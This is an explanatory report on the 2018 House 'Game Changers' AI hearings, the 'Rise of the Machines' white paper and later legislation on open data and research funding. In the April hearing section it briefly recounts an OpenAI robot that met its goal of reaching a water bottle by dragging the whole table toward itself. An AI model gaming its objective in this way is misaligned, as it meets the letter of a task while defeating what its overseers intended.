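# Will Hurd's 2018 artificial intelligence hearings and the House white paper "Rise of the Machines"

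## What were the hearings, and what were members of Congress told?

Will Hurd, a Republican from Texas, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, led the subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that held three hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) between February and April 2018, a series they called "Game Changers". On 25 September 2018 they published a 15-page white paper that drew on the hearings, "Rise of the Machines". The paper is a staff report and has no legal force.

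Hurd chaired the Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. He had been a CIA officer before entering Congress in 2015 and had a degree in computer science, though he told the witnesses he could help them only if AI ran on Fortran 77, a 1970s programming language. Kelly, in the House since 2013, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the panel. She and Hurd got on well, and he introduced her at one hearing as "the woman, the myth, the legend".

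An oversight subcommittee exists mainly to question the government. It can call officials and outside experts, put them under oath and publish what it learns. Its parent committee writes some law, including law on how federal agencies buy and run their computers, but most law that would affect AI starts in other committees. The Science Committee handles the research agencies, and Energy and Commerce handles much of consumer privacy. When the April hearing turned to companies' legal liability, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pointed out that the Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction over that issue.

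The Appropriations Committee is responsible for spending, which Congress splits into two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and usually caps its cost. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, and it can provide less than the cap or nothing. The president's annual budget request, which members argued about in March, is only a proposal, and Congress can ignore it.

Hurd opened the first hearing by saying that he wanted a clear idea of what the United States must do to remain the world leader in AI, according to *Game Changers* (2018), the House Oversight Committee's printed record of the series. In March he added a second aim, that AI should make every dealing a citizen has with the federal government faster, cheaper and more secure. He was thinking of the people who called his office, frustrated over veterans' benefits and Social Security. The committee set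 a more modest aim when it announced the series. It said that few people in government or business clearly understood AI and that the hearings should increase understanding of it.

### 14 February: companies and researchers

The first panel had two witnesses from chipmakers, Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel and Ian Buck of NVIDIA, and two researchers, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech and Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They mostly agreed on what they wanted from Washington, which the House Oversight Committee later summarized as government data, research money and help training a workforce. Khosrowshahi asked Congress to quickly pass the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill to make non-sensitive federal data freely available to the public. He also backed the AI JOBS Act, which would have the Labor Department study which workers AI was likely to displace. Buck wanted every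 major agency to start using AI, and Hurd promised to begin asking agencies' technology chiefs about it.

The witnesses were vaguer when Kelly asked how much the government should spend on research each year. After a silence, Etzioni suggested much more than China, then admitted that he did not know exactly what China spent. Khosrowshahi did not have the numbers either, but thought an extra $3 billion would do a great deal. The witnesses were more specific when Hurd asked which federal datasets researchers should get. Isbell said all of them. Khosrowshahi would have started with weather data, which contains nothing private, and Buck most wanted health data, which he conceded was sensitive. Etzioni asked for taxpayer-funded research papers that journals kept behind paywalls.

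The panel split over whether the law should require AI systems to be open to examination. Isbell said an algorithm should be "inspectable", meaning that outsiders can see what kind of data it learned from and that it can explain its decisions. He said it is useful to know, for example, that a medical system learned to detect heart attacks mostly from men. A system that gives its reason for rating an applicant a higher risk is also harder to abuse than one that gives only the rating. Kelly had already cited software that some judges used to predict reoffending. Two years earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software was twice as likely to label Black defendants a higher risk as white defendants.

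Etzioni also wanted transparent systems but thought it a mistake to require transparency by law. Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, bases this view on how machine learning works. People choose categories, such as cats and dogs, and label many examples by hand. An algorithm then fits a statistical model to the labelled examples, and the model sorts new cases. A model fitted to millions or billions of examples does not come with a readable list of reasons. Etzioni asked the members whether they would want their child diagnosed by a highly transparent system that is 80 percent accurate or a less transparent one that is 99 percent accurate.

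Etzioni's example is invented, and nobody on the panel offered evidence that transparency reduces accuracy by anything like 19 points. It also addresses only half of what Isbell asked for. Disclosing that the training data came mostly from men would not make the 99 percent system less accurate, and it would help people check for the kind of problem that concerned Isbell, since an average of 99 percent can hide a much worse rate for women. Etzioni's dilemma is a serious objection to a general rule that every system must explain every decision. Route Fifty's *House dives into artificial intelligence* (2018) similarly reported that all four witnesses accepted that biased data leads to biased applications but agreed less on the remedy.

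Isbell told a story about bias from his student days at MIT. A friend complained that Isbell was breaking the lab's face recognition software, because the researchers had built it using pictures of people with much lighter skin. They fixed it, and the algorithms improved. Isbell said such assumptions can go unnoticed for decades. Etzioni replied that human judges are biased too, and worse when they are hungry, so the goal should be a system that improves on present practice. He thought anyone who insists on a bias-free system will fail.

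Etzioni did favour some regulation. He argued that AI changes too fast and is too hard to separate from ordinary software to regulate as a field, so he would leave research alone and regulate applications. His examples were self-driving cars, where state and city rules were already a patchwork, and a talking Barbie that records what a child tells it. His written testimony added that every AI system should have an off switch and that its owner should be as responsible for what it does as for an ordinary car. He also wanted AI to identify itself, so that a bot could not pass for a person. Khosrowshahi objected to this labelling requirement. He said California now put cancer warnings on so many foods and buildings that the warnings had become uninformative, and that the same could happen with AI labels. Adapting a dilemma Etzioni had posed, he also asked whether people would prefer a labelled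 system that performed worse to an unlabelled one that performed better. This argument is weaker than the one about warning fatigue, since a label need not change how well a system performs. Khosrowshahi generally advised a "light touch", a phrase Etzioni adopted.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked in MIT's AI lab in the 1990s, sat in as a guest and asked each witness how far AI was from passing the Turing test. A machine passes the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, if a human judge cannot reliably tell it from a person by conversation alone. Khosrowshahi said twenty years or more. Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pressed him, said decades. Etzioni warned that the test mostly measures human gullibility and said machines would pass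 it much sooner than that, while true human-level intelligence was at least 20 or 25 years away.

Etzioni was right about the Turing test. Seven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which ran the test in Finnish, notes that other versions have given different results. Etzioni's date for human-level intelligence is not until 2038, but Bergen told the university that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do.

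### 7 March: the agencies

The second panel consisted of government officials. John Everett was a deputy office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and Keith Nakasone worked on technology purchasing at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Douglas Maughan ran cybersecurity research at the Department of Homeland Security. James Kurose headed computer science at the National Science Foundation (NSF). He testified that the NSF provided 83 percent of federal support for basic computer science research at universities (*Testimony of James F Kurose*, 2018).

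According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Hurd admitted that he had expected to find little AI in federal use. The witnesses gave examples, several of them pilot projects. GSA was testing a tool that checked the government's published requests for bids against the rules. NSF was trying out software that grouped research proposals to help staff pick suitable reviewers. Maughan's division had built a system that could block more than 120,000 unwanted phone calls a month, including robocalls, and he thought the same technique could protect emergency lines from attackers who flood them with calls.

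Everett was the most sceptical of the four about adoption. He said agencies should first identify their problem, then ask whether AI addresses it and what the AI will cost over its whole life. Hurd asked how a manager would do that and where someone at the Census Bureau could learn more. Kurose offered to put them in touch with the NSF staff on the reviewer project. GSA had an office that linked more than 2,000 managers across federal, state and local agencies, but nobody mentioned it in reply, which suggests that a manager who wanted to learn about AI in 2018 had to know already whom to contact.

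Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, asked how the public could trust decisions that nobody could explain, and Everett described a new DARPA programme called Explainable AI. Software that identifies a bird in a photograph, for example, should also be able to list the features it used, such as a red crest and a black stripe on the wing, and show that it relied on the right part of the picture. If research like this succeeds, Etzioni's dilemma will become less severe. Everett expected the results to spread slowly.

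Kurose divided the field in a way that the white paper later adopted. Narrow AI solves a specific task in a well-defined area, such as recognising speech. General AI would carry what it had learned in one setting over to another, as an 18-month-old child does, and in the end grasp intent and meaning. He called it a grand challenge. (In April, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI told Hurd that systems able to handle more general tasks were probably decades away, and added that others on her panel might disagree.)

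Most of the argument that afternoon was about money. Kelly said that President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2019 would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent and give NSF almost 29 percent less than it had spent in 2017. She contrasted these cuts with a forecast from NSF and its governing board that China would overtake the United States in research spending by the end of 2018.

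Kelly's figure of a 29 percent cut to NSF probably described the budget request before an addendum was added. Kurose told the subcommittee that the request and its addendum would together fund NSF at $7.5 billion, the same as Congress had enacted for 2017. A 29 percent cut from that level would have left about $5.3 billion. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought that NSF faced a cut of $9 billion, which is more than the agency's entire budget.

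Kurose gave better evidence that a lack of money was holding research back. NSF had put more than $120 million into core AI research in fiscal 2017. It had turned away another $174 million in proposals in the same field that its reviewers had rated competitive or highly competitive. Hurd responded, "Wow". These figures do not depend on which version of the request one reads, and they show that NSF could have more than doubled its core AI programme without lowering its standards much, if at all.

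Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, walked Everett through the history of the internet, GPS and drones, all of which began with federal research money, and asked which future invention a 21 percent cut would prevent. It is a good argument for funding research in general, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on AI. Mitchell argued the other side, asking whether any of the four witnesses would turn down more money. None would, and he took that as proof that Congress has to set priorities and find savings to pay for them. The members present could not settle the matter because another committee controlled the money.

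### 18 April: what should government do?

By the third hearing, according to the House Oversight Committee's summary, the series had narrowed to the question of government's appropriate role. The witnesses were Lyons, whose Partnership on AI brought technology companies together with academics and civil society groups; Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body with 2,200 member companies; Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard; and Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory whose system for playing the video game Dota 2 demonstrated what AI could do.

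Clark offered the most developed proposal. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he told members that existing regulatory tools were insufficient because the technology was moving too fast, and that the answer was norms, a shared sense among developers of what is right and wrong to do with AI. Researchers might, for instance, assess the possible harms of a technique before they publish it. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) added that once the community has settled its conventions, they can become templates for law. As evidence that norms work, he cited bias in AI, where outside researchers had exposed faults and companies had usually corrected them without a statute requiring it.

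Issa tested this with a question about weapons. The United States had put strict export controls on satellites and nuclear technology, and he asked why it did not do the same for AI. Clark replied that AI runs on consumer hardware and rests on mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country, which leaves no specific thing to control. Issa asked whether companies like Facebook and Google had a duty to build safety mechanisms into powerful tools. Clark agreed that they did, but raised the problem of making sure that everyone used such mechanisms. He had just said that there would be two stages when Issa interrupted with a remark about Kim Jong-un, and the hearing never returned to the problem. It is the weak point of the case for norms, because a hostile government or a criminal lacks the concern for reputation that may well lead a company to fix a biased product when researchers embarrass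 it.

Clark's other proposal, a "measurement moonshot", met no resistance. He helped to run the AI Index, a project linked to Stanford University that tracks AI progress, and he listed things that nobody could measure. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard test environments. There was little information on where governments and companies had deployed AI, and hardly any coordinated assessment of whether it was ready for hospitals. He could not tell Kelly how many jobs a manufacturing region would lose to a new industrial robot, because no good economic model existed, and without one the government could not know where to spend on retraining.

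He suggested putting one agency in charge of measuring AI, and thought the logical choice was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops measurement methods and technical standards. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. And he wanted many more public competitions like the DARPA races that had started the self-driving car industry. Shapiro and Buchanan both took up measurement too. It was about the least controversial proposal in the series, probably because it didn't commit anyone to a rule. The trade outlet FedScoop led its report with the witnesses' warning that the United States was well placed to shape ethical norms for AI but could easily lose that position.

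Kelly pressed on privacy shortly after it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Buchanan told her that an organisation that cannot protect data should not collect it, and he described two technical remedies. The first is to process data on the user's own phone, so that there is no central store to steal. The second is differential privacy, which he explained with an example in which every member of Congress is asked whether they have committed a crime. Each member flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. On average, half the answers are honest, a quarter are random yeses and a quarter are random noes. If 30 percent of all answers are yes, about 25 points are random and the other 5 come from the honest half, so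 about a tenth of the members have committed a crime, but nobody can tell which ones. Buchanan said companies seldom take such measures because they require great skill and because some companies' business depends on seeing the data.

Shapiro saw privacy more as a trade, as when shoppers give a supermarket their purchase history in return for coupons. He thought this was fair as long as companies were clear about the terms, and conceded that they had not been. He criticized the European Union's new data protection law, the GDPR, saying it would slow innovation and would kill people by stopping hospitals from sharing records. He offered no evidence for the claim about deaths. He and Issa liked the idea of safe harbours, which protect companies from some lawsuits if they follow agreed practices. Buchanan was wary of the idea because current practices were so far from good, and he said Congress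 might lock them in and think its work was done.

Hurd asked whether the first rule of ethical AI should be that people can audit an algorithm's decisions, which he thought most people agreed on. Buchanan told him it would start more of an argument than he expected. He gave a version of Etzioni's dilemma, saying that making a system explainable often makes it less effective, and that a patient might not care how a system finds a cancer as long as it finds it. But he thought explanations were vital wherever bias was a danger. Clark compared AI to disaster workers, who cannot always say why they did something but whose training we trust. Issa, who had just played the members a recording of the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, did not accept good results as a substitute for being able to question the algorithm. The tax service's computers had failed on filing day that same week, and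 officials knew only that they had to fix them.

Hurd also asked about predicting crime, including the software that helped decide whether someone should leave jail. Shapiro would allow prediction in airport security but doubted that it made sense for prisoners' release. Clark described a robot at OpenAI that researchers had trained to reach for a bottle of water. It learned to drag the whole table towards itself, which met the goal in a way nobody had wanted. He said that when a system makes a prediction about a person, there may be no easy way to spot a similar failure. Buchanan repeated a saying that machine learning is money laundering for bias, because prejudiced data goes in and an impartial-looking score comes out. He was most alarmed that the companies behind sentencing software often kept its workings secret. Nobody defended using an accurate black box for these decisions. This suggests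 that the February disagreement was really about when a correct answer is enough, as it mostly is for a patient, and when the person affected is also owed a reason he can contest.

At the end, Hurd asked what Congress should do next. Buchanan wanted committees to work on matters that were important but not yet urgent. Clark asked for more discussions that ended in something specific to measure. Shapiro did not expect legislation to come easily and suggested a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement that would set a national goal, such as cutting road deaths by a certain date. Hurd had promised at the start of the afternoon to publish a summary of the series, with steps to take, in the coming weeks. He and Kelly published it in September.

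## What did the white paper recommend?

Staff from both parties worked together on *Rise of the Machines*, meeting with experts from universities, companies and government and reading existing work on AI (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). The paper's evidence is therefore mostly second-hand, drawn from hearing testimony, other people's studies and press reports. Much of its advice is mild, probably because either party could have objected to anything stronger.

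*Rise of the Machines* gives examples only of narrow AI and does little more than define general AI. In the week of publication, an interviewer asked Hurd whether general AI would need controls like those on nuclear power plants. He said he did not know, according to OODA Loop's *The Future of AI Policy is Largely Unwritten*. He did not expect general AI until quantum computing had matured, and thought there was time to debate the question during what he called the period of "dumb AI". Language models running on conventional chips now write, translate and program, moving between tasks as general AI would. Leaving general AI out was reasonable in 2018, but as a result the paper gives no advice on the kind of system that now dominates the field.

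The central claim of "Rise of the Machines" is that American leadership in AI is no longer guaranteed. The paper credits that lead partly to past federal spending on research, and quotes Buck and Khosrowshahi, who said in February that this spending was flat and falling behind other countries'. It warns that the United States could lose its advantage in cybersecurity if Russia or China overtook it in AI, and that the leading builders of AI weapons might then be states with little interest in the laws of war. For the second warning, it cites one page from a think tank's website. The paper counts free speech, privacy and the rule of law among America's advantages, but cautions against presuming that they will secure its lead.

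### Four challenges

On jobs, Hurd and Kelly contrasted two alarming studies with two more reassuring ones. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2017 that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need to find new occupations. In 2013, researchers at Oxford University had put 47 percent of American jobs at risk. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in March 2018 that about 14 percent of its members' jobs faced a high risk of automation. The accountancy firm Deloitte, using 140 years of British census data, found that new technology had created more jobs than it had eliminated.

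These studies measure different things. McKinsey's estimate counts people who change occupation, and they may not end up out of work. Hurd and Kelly also offer the OECD's 14 percent as evidence that AI can increase jobs, but it is only a lower estimate of how many jobs are at risk. They conclude that the future of work is uncertain and that governments should invest more in education and retraining. Retraining would help under any of the forecasts, but a programme for 47 percent of jobs would be more than three times the size of one for 14 percent. Hurd and Kelly do not say which to plan for.

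"Rise of the Machines" uses the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, as its main privacy example. Hackers reached the personal data of about 145.5 million Americans, including Social Security numbers. Nothing in the paper's account of the breach involves AI, but the breach shows that large stores of personal data are dangerous, and AI gives companies a reason to build more of them. Smart speakers are a better example because they listen constantly for a command and can overhear hours of conversation. Police had already begun asking companies for recordings.

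The trade outlet MeriTalk noted that the witnesses had disagreed about the remedy. Buchanan wanted companies to build in stricter safeguards, while Etzioni and Shapiro wanted rules for particular applications. Hurd and Kelly recommended that agencies review how existing privacy law applies to AI and update their regulations where necessary. This avoids choosing between the witnesses but leaves a gap, because agencies can update their rules only within the powers Congress has given them. Hurd and Kelly listed federal laws that cover particular areas, such as health records, children's online privacy and financial firms, but did not ask Congress for a general privacy law.

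On bias, "Rise of the Machines" relies on ProPublica's study of risk scores but misstates its finding. The finding concerned only defendants who did not reoffend, but the paper's sentence reads as if none of the Black defendants whom the software rated high risk committed another crime. The mistake does not affect the recommendation. Federal, state and local agencies that use AI to make consequential decisions about people should ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable", a phrase that adopts Isbell's word from the February hearing.

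This recommendation is narrower than Isbell's proposal because it applies only to government. Hurd and Kelly also worry about biased systems in finance and medicine, but they would require nothing new of private lenders or hospitals. They also leave open who may inspect the algorithms. A prisoner who wants to contest his score would gain little if only the agency's own staff could examine the algorithm. According to Federal Times, Hurd told reporters that whether and how the public would see the information was a question that still needed to be asked.

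The last challenge is malicious use. The main source is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that OpenAI co-authored. It forecast more effective and more finely targeted cyberattacks unless defences improved. Hurd and Kelly also cite a survey by Cylance, a cybersecurity firm, in which 62 percent of security experts expected attackers to use AI within a year. Like the 2018 report, they divide the danger into digital, physical and political. Researchers had shown that a few stickers on a stop sign could mislead a self-driving car, and fake videos could make disinformation more convincing.

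*Rise of the Machines* recommends only that the government consider how people could use AI to do harm and prepare to reduce that harm. The House Oversight Committee's press release for the paper, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists this among its "concrete recommendations". The law firm Akin Gump described the paper more fairly in *Policymakers Focusing in on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which told clients that the paper made no recommendations on malicious use.

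### The recommendations

Hurd and Kelly set no tests of success, so the last column of this table gives a reasonable minimum for each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Addressee | What would count as carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase federal research spending steadily | The federal government; in practice Congress, which provides the money | Appropriations for the research agencies that rise year after year, faster than inflation |
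| Improve the education and retraining of workers | Federal, state and local agencies, with employers, unions and educators | Programmes with their own money and with workers enrolled |
| Train the government's current and future workforce in AI | The federal government | Funded courses that federal staff actually take |
| Review privacy rules for their effect on AI and update them where necessary | Federal agencies | Published reviews, and amended rules where a review finds a gap |
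| Make algorithms accountable and inspectable when they support consequential decisions about people | Federal, state and local agencies that use them | A binding duty to let outsiders examine the training data and the decisions |
| Work with universities, non-profits and companies on bias | Federal, state and local governments | Joint work that produces methods agencies then use |
| Check whether existing regulation covers a risk before adding to it | The federal government | A documented check before each new rule |
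| Agree on a standard for measuring safety and security before any new regulation | The federal government, with NIST as a key player, and private standards bodies | A published standard that companies and regulators both use |
| Pass the OPEN Government Data Act | The Senate, then the president and his administration | A signed law, and agencies releasing their data under it |
| Hold a Grand Challenge, a prize contest that uses data to solve a problem | Nobody in particular | A contest with a stated goal, a prize and usable data |
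| Examine AI's role in each committee's area | Every congressional committee | A hearing or inquiry on AI in every committee |

Hurd and Kelly call more research spending their chief recommendation and name seven agencies that should get more money, including NSF and NASA. They do not say how much more or which agency should come first. They mention neither Khosrowshahi's suggested increase nor Kurose's figure for the good proposals that NSF had turned away, though either could have been a starting point. They set no dates, and the closest they come to a deadline is asking the administration to implement the data act as quickly as possible.

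Much of the advice is for agencies, which a subcommittee can question but cannot command by publishing a paper. It has even less power over state and local governments. Several recommendations ask these bodies to "engage" with others, which they could do by holding a single meeting. The data act is the only bill that Hurd and Kelly ask Congress to pass, and the House had already passed it unanimously. They do not mention the AI JOBS Act, which Khosrowshahi had backed, or Clark's idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. But most of these subjects belonged to other committees. Hurd and Kelly had counted only six congressional hearings on AI, three of them their own, so a general call for other committees to start work had some value.

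The Grand Challenge proposal is more developed. It is modeled on DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars, which offered $1 million to the winner. In the first year no vehicle got further than 7.5 miles, but eighteen months later five teams finished a 132-mile course. Hurd told reporters that the weather agency NOAA and the health agencies had data that could support an AI contest, and Kelly suggested a partnership with private companies, Federal Times reported. They did not choose a problem for the contestants to solve, and a contest "using data to solve a problem" needs a goal as clear as the desert race's finish line.

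### A standard before any new rule

Hurd and Kelly approve of the government's hands-off treatment of the internet in the 1990s, when Congress passed some general laws but did not manage the details. Their recommendation with the widest consequences is a single sentence, which says that, at a minimum, a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products "should precede any new regulations". Read literally, this means no new rules on AI, whatever their subject, until people agree on how to measure whether AI is safe.

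There is a good case for this order. A regulator who requires a diagnostic system to be safe must be able to tell whether it is, and Clark had explained in April how little anyone could measure. Without a common test, each agency might invent its own, and companies would have to satisfy all of them. A hasty rule can also write a poor practice into law, which was Buchanan's worry about safe harbours.

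Hurd and Kelly do not say who has to agree on the standard, or what happens if they never do. A company that expected to lose from regulation could delay it by disputing the standard. Some rules need no such standard. Etzioni wanted bots to identify themselves, and a regulator can check that without a measure of safety. Other rules may have to come before the standard. Clark had complained that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and requiring them to report those figures would have helped NIST write a standard.

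The condition also fits badly with the rest of the paper. A standard for safety and security would not measure racial bias or the misuse of personal data, yet new rules on both would have to wait for it. Perhaps Hurd and Kelly meant to exempt changes to existing rules, since they ask agencies to update privacy regulations, but they do not say so. The condition makes sense for rules that require a product to reach a certain level of safety, but it would needlessly delay simple rules if applied to every rule.

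### China's research spending

To support their call for more research money, Hurd and Kelly say that China's funding for research and development rose 200 percent from 2000 to 2015, citing the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Board's data show a far larger rise. According to the NSF's *2018 Digest* (2018), China spent $33.0 billion in 2000 and $408.8 billion in 2015, an increase of about 1,140 percent. A 200 percent rise would have brought spending to only $99 billion, a level China passed in 2006. Inflation does not explain the difference. According to the Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), spending after inflation grew 18 percent a year up to 2010 and 12 percent a year from then to 2015, which compounds to roughly a ninefold increase.

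The other claim is the forecast Kelly had cited in March, that China would pass the United States in research and development spending by the end of 2018. *Rise of the Machines* reports it correctly, including the condition that current trends continue. The source, the National Science Board's *Statement on Global Research and Development (R&D) Investments* (2018), consists of a one-sentence forecast and a chart that extends both countries' past spending along straight lines.

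China did not overtake the United States in R&D spending in 2018. The United States spent $618.1 billion that year and China $465.3 billion, about three-quarters as much, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Cross-National Comparisons of R&D Performance*. Part of the reason is that later data lowered China's 2015 figure to $366.1 billion, so it had started further behind than the Board thought. Growth in American spending also sped up, from 17 percent between 2012 and 2015 to 22 percent between 2015 and 2018.

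China probably did take the lead, six years late. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Executive Summary* estimates that in 2024 China spent $1.028 trillion on research and the United States spent $1.009 trillion. All these comparisons convert yuan into dollars by what each currency buys at home, and small changes in the rate affect the result. China leads by 2 percent if 3.5 yuan buy as much research as a dollar, but OECD (2026) calculates that at 4 yuan it would be 5 to 10 percent behind. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States.

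Even accurate figures for total research spending would be weak evidence for the recommendation. They cover research in all fields, including drugs and aircraft, and business paid for 75 percent of US research in 2024. A country could lead in total research spending while its government neglected AI, or the reverse. Hurd and Kelly nevertheless describe their chart as showing China's growing investment in AI.

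### Reception, and a hearing on China

The trade press mostly summarized the paper without testing its claims. HPCwire, which covers supercomputing, called it a fast read that was "full of worry" and repeated the 200 percent figure without comment. It also described the paper as setting the stage for broader government oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to hold off on new rules. In the health press, Miliard's *AI research needs more funding at NIH, NIST and others* treated the paper largely as a case for giving research agencies more money. On the press call, Hurd asked for a national strategy for AI, which the paper does not explicitly recommend. He said the country was in a race with China.

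The subcommittee held a hearing on China the next morning, 26 September, covering AI, semiconductors, 5G networks and quantum computing. Hurd said that China wanted to replace the United States, not join it, according to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's transcript, *Countering China* (2018). Kelly repeated the spending forecast but gave two dates for it in one speech, first the following year and then the end of 2018. She blamed President Trump's tariffs for hurting farmers in Illinois and his immigration policies for driving away skilled workers. Hurd, a member of the president's party, wanted to find alternatives to tariffs and agreed with Kelly that education and immigration were two ways to solve the problem.

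The witnesses supported parts of these recommendations. John Neuffer of the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for more federal research money and an end to the tariffs on chips, which he said hurt only American firms. Rob Atkinson, who ran a technology policy think tank, wanted the United States to organise its allies to press China together, as American and European officials had once done to defeat a Chinese rule that forced foreign firms to hand over technology. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation warned against assuming that China would fall behind if it could no longer steal technology, because it had invested heavily in its own research. Sarah Cook of Freedom House, which monitors political rights, also asked for a national AI strategy covering five to ten years that would set out the state of research, the threats and opportunities, and the gaps to fill.

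## Did Congress act on research money, open data, standards and skills?

The OPEN Government Data Act, the only bill that Hurd and Kelly asked Congress to pass, became law on 14 January 2019, less than four months after the white paper. By the end of 2022 Congress had also passed laws on AI research, technical standards and training for federal staff. Other members wrote these laws, and little connects them to the hearings. Agencies missed many of the laws' deadlines, and Congress often provided less money than the laws allowed.

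### Open data

Two Democrats, Representative Derek Kilmer and Senator Brian Schatz, introduced the first version of the data act in April 2016, according to *Data.gov* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing. In September 2017 a commission on the use of evidence in policymaking recommended that agencies publish more about the data they held. The House passed the act that November as part of a larger bill, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act. Khosrowshahi endorsed the data act at the first hearing three months later.

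The Senate acted in December 2018, after the white paper had called on it to. But the larger bill had powerful sponsors in Paul Ryan, the Speaker of the House, and Senator Patty Murray, and the commission's work is enough to explain why it passed. At most, the testimony from Intel and NVIDIA gave senators one more reason to vote for it.

The act makes federal data "open by default", meaning agencies publish it without waiting for someone to ask. Each agency must list all its data in an inventory, and GSA must combine the inventories in one public catalogue. GSA uses Data.gov, a website the Obama administration launched in 2009. It describes datasets and links to them but mostly does not store them. Agencies can withhold any data they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions include national security and personal privacy.

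OMB, the White House office that instructs agencies, had until July 2019 to tell them how to build the inventories. It also had to report on their compliance by January 2020 and then every two years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that OMB had done neither. The 24 largest agencies had all posted inventories anyway, but GAO could not establish how often the agencies updated them (*Open Data*, 2020).

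OMB circulated draft guidance in September 2020 and issued the final version on 15 January 2025, five and a half years late and in the last week of the Biden administration. OMB's director, Young (2025), listed innovation in AI among its aims in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) explains that an agency may exclude a dataset only if it would in fact refuse to release the data, not simply because an exemption could apply. The guidance can also cover a database that belongs to a contractor.

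Congress defined data as any "recorded information", but in its guidance, OMB asks agencies to list only data with some structure, such as a table or a database of images, and lets them judge how much structure is enough. An agency can therefore leave out loose documents and recordings. This matters more for AI now than it would have in 2018, because language models learn mostly from ordinary text.

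Some agencies have since acted. The National Archives published its open data plan in August 2025, according to its *Open Data*, and agencies had until 30 September 2026 to complete assessments of their data. But OMB told GAO in March 2025 that it had no news about the compliance report, and the Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that OMB had apparently still not published one. Without that report, people outside OMB can't easily tell how much of the data that should be open actually is.

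Data.gov is a poor substitute for the report. A link in the catalogue may lead to an error page because the agency has taken the data down, and some datasets are missing because nobody has described them properly. The act does not require agencies to keep published data online. A 2017 bill would have made them give notice and reasons before removing some kinds of data, but it did not become law.

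### Research money

Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, overriding President Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and backed a network of research institutes. It also authorized about $6.3 billion over five years, including $4.8 billion for NSF, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for NIST. The leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, had introduced the bill in March 2020.

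The act did much of what the white paper recommended, but there is little documented connection between them. After the white paper, Hurd and Kelly worked on a project with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* describes the project as partly an effort to advance the white paper. The project led to a resolution on a national AI strategy, which the two members planned to introduce in September 2020, according to BPC Action (2020). The House adopted a version that December, after negotiators had settled the text of the defence act.

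The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in August 2018, six weeks before the white paper, is a more likely influence. Its 15 commissioners had received more than 200 briefings by November 2019, and most of the recommendations they made in March 2020 went into the same defence act. In 2021 the commission proposed doubling civilian AI research spending every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, but Congress provided far less.

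Not every agency received what the National AI Initiative Act had authorized. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, gives each agency's own estimate of its AI research. Each estimate combines programmes that are mainly about AI with the AI share of other programmes. For fiscal 2025, the last year the act covered, the sums compare as follows.

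| Agency | Authorized in the 2021 act ($ million) | Estimated AI research ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 1,055 | 890 |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | 262 | 560 |
| NIST | 94 | 56 |

The comparison is rough, because the act lists particular activities while the estimates cover any AI research. NSF still fell short of its authorized sum, and only $549 million of its total was for programmes mainly about AI. NIST got about three-fifths of its authorized sum. The Energy Department spent more than twice its authorized sum, presumably because it had other authority to fund AI in its laboratories. According to NITRD, funding for the research institutes from all agencies fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024.

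The exact growth in AI research spending since the hearings is unknown. President Trump ordered a government-wide count in February 2019, and NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* uses the fiscal 2020 budget request as its baseline, so there are no comparable figures for 2018 and 2019. The 2021 and 2022 figures in the next table come from FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies*. The last three rows are NITRD's totals minus the Defense Department's share.

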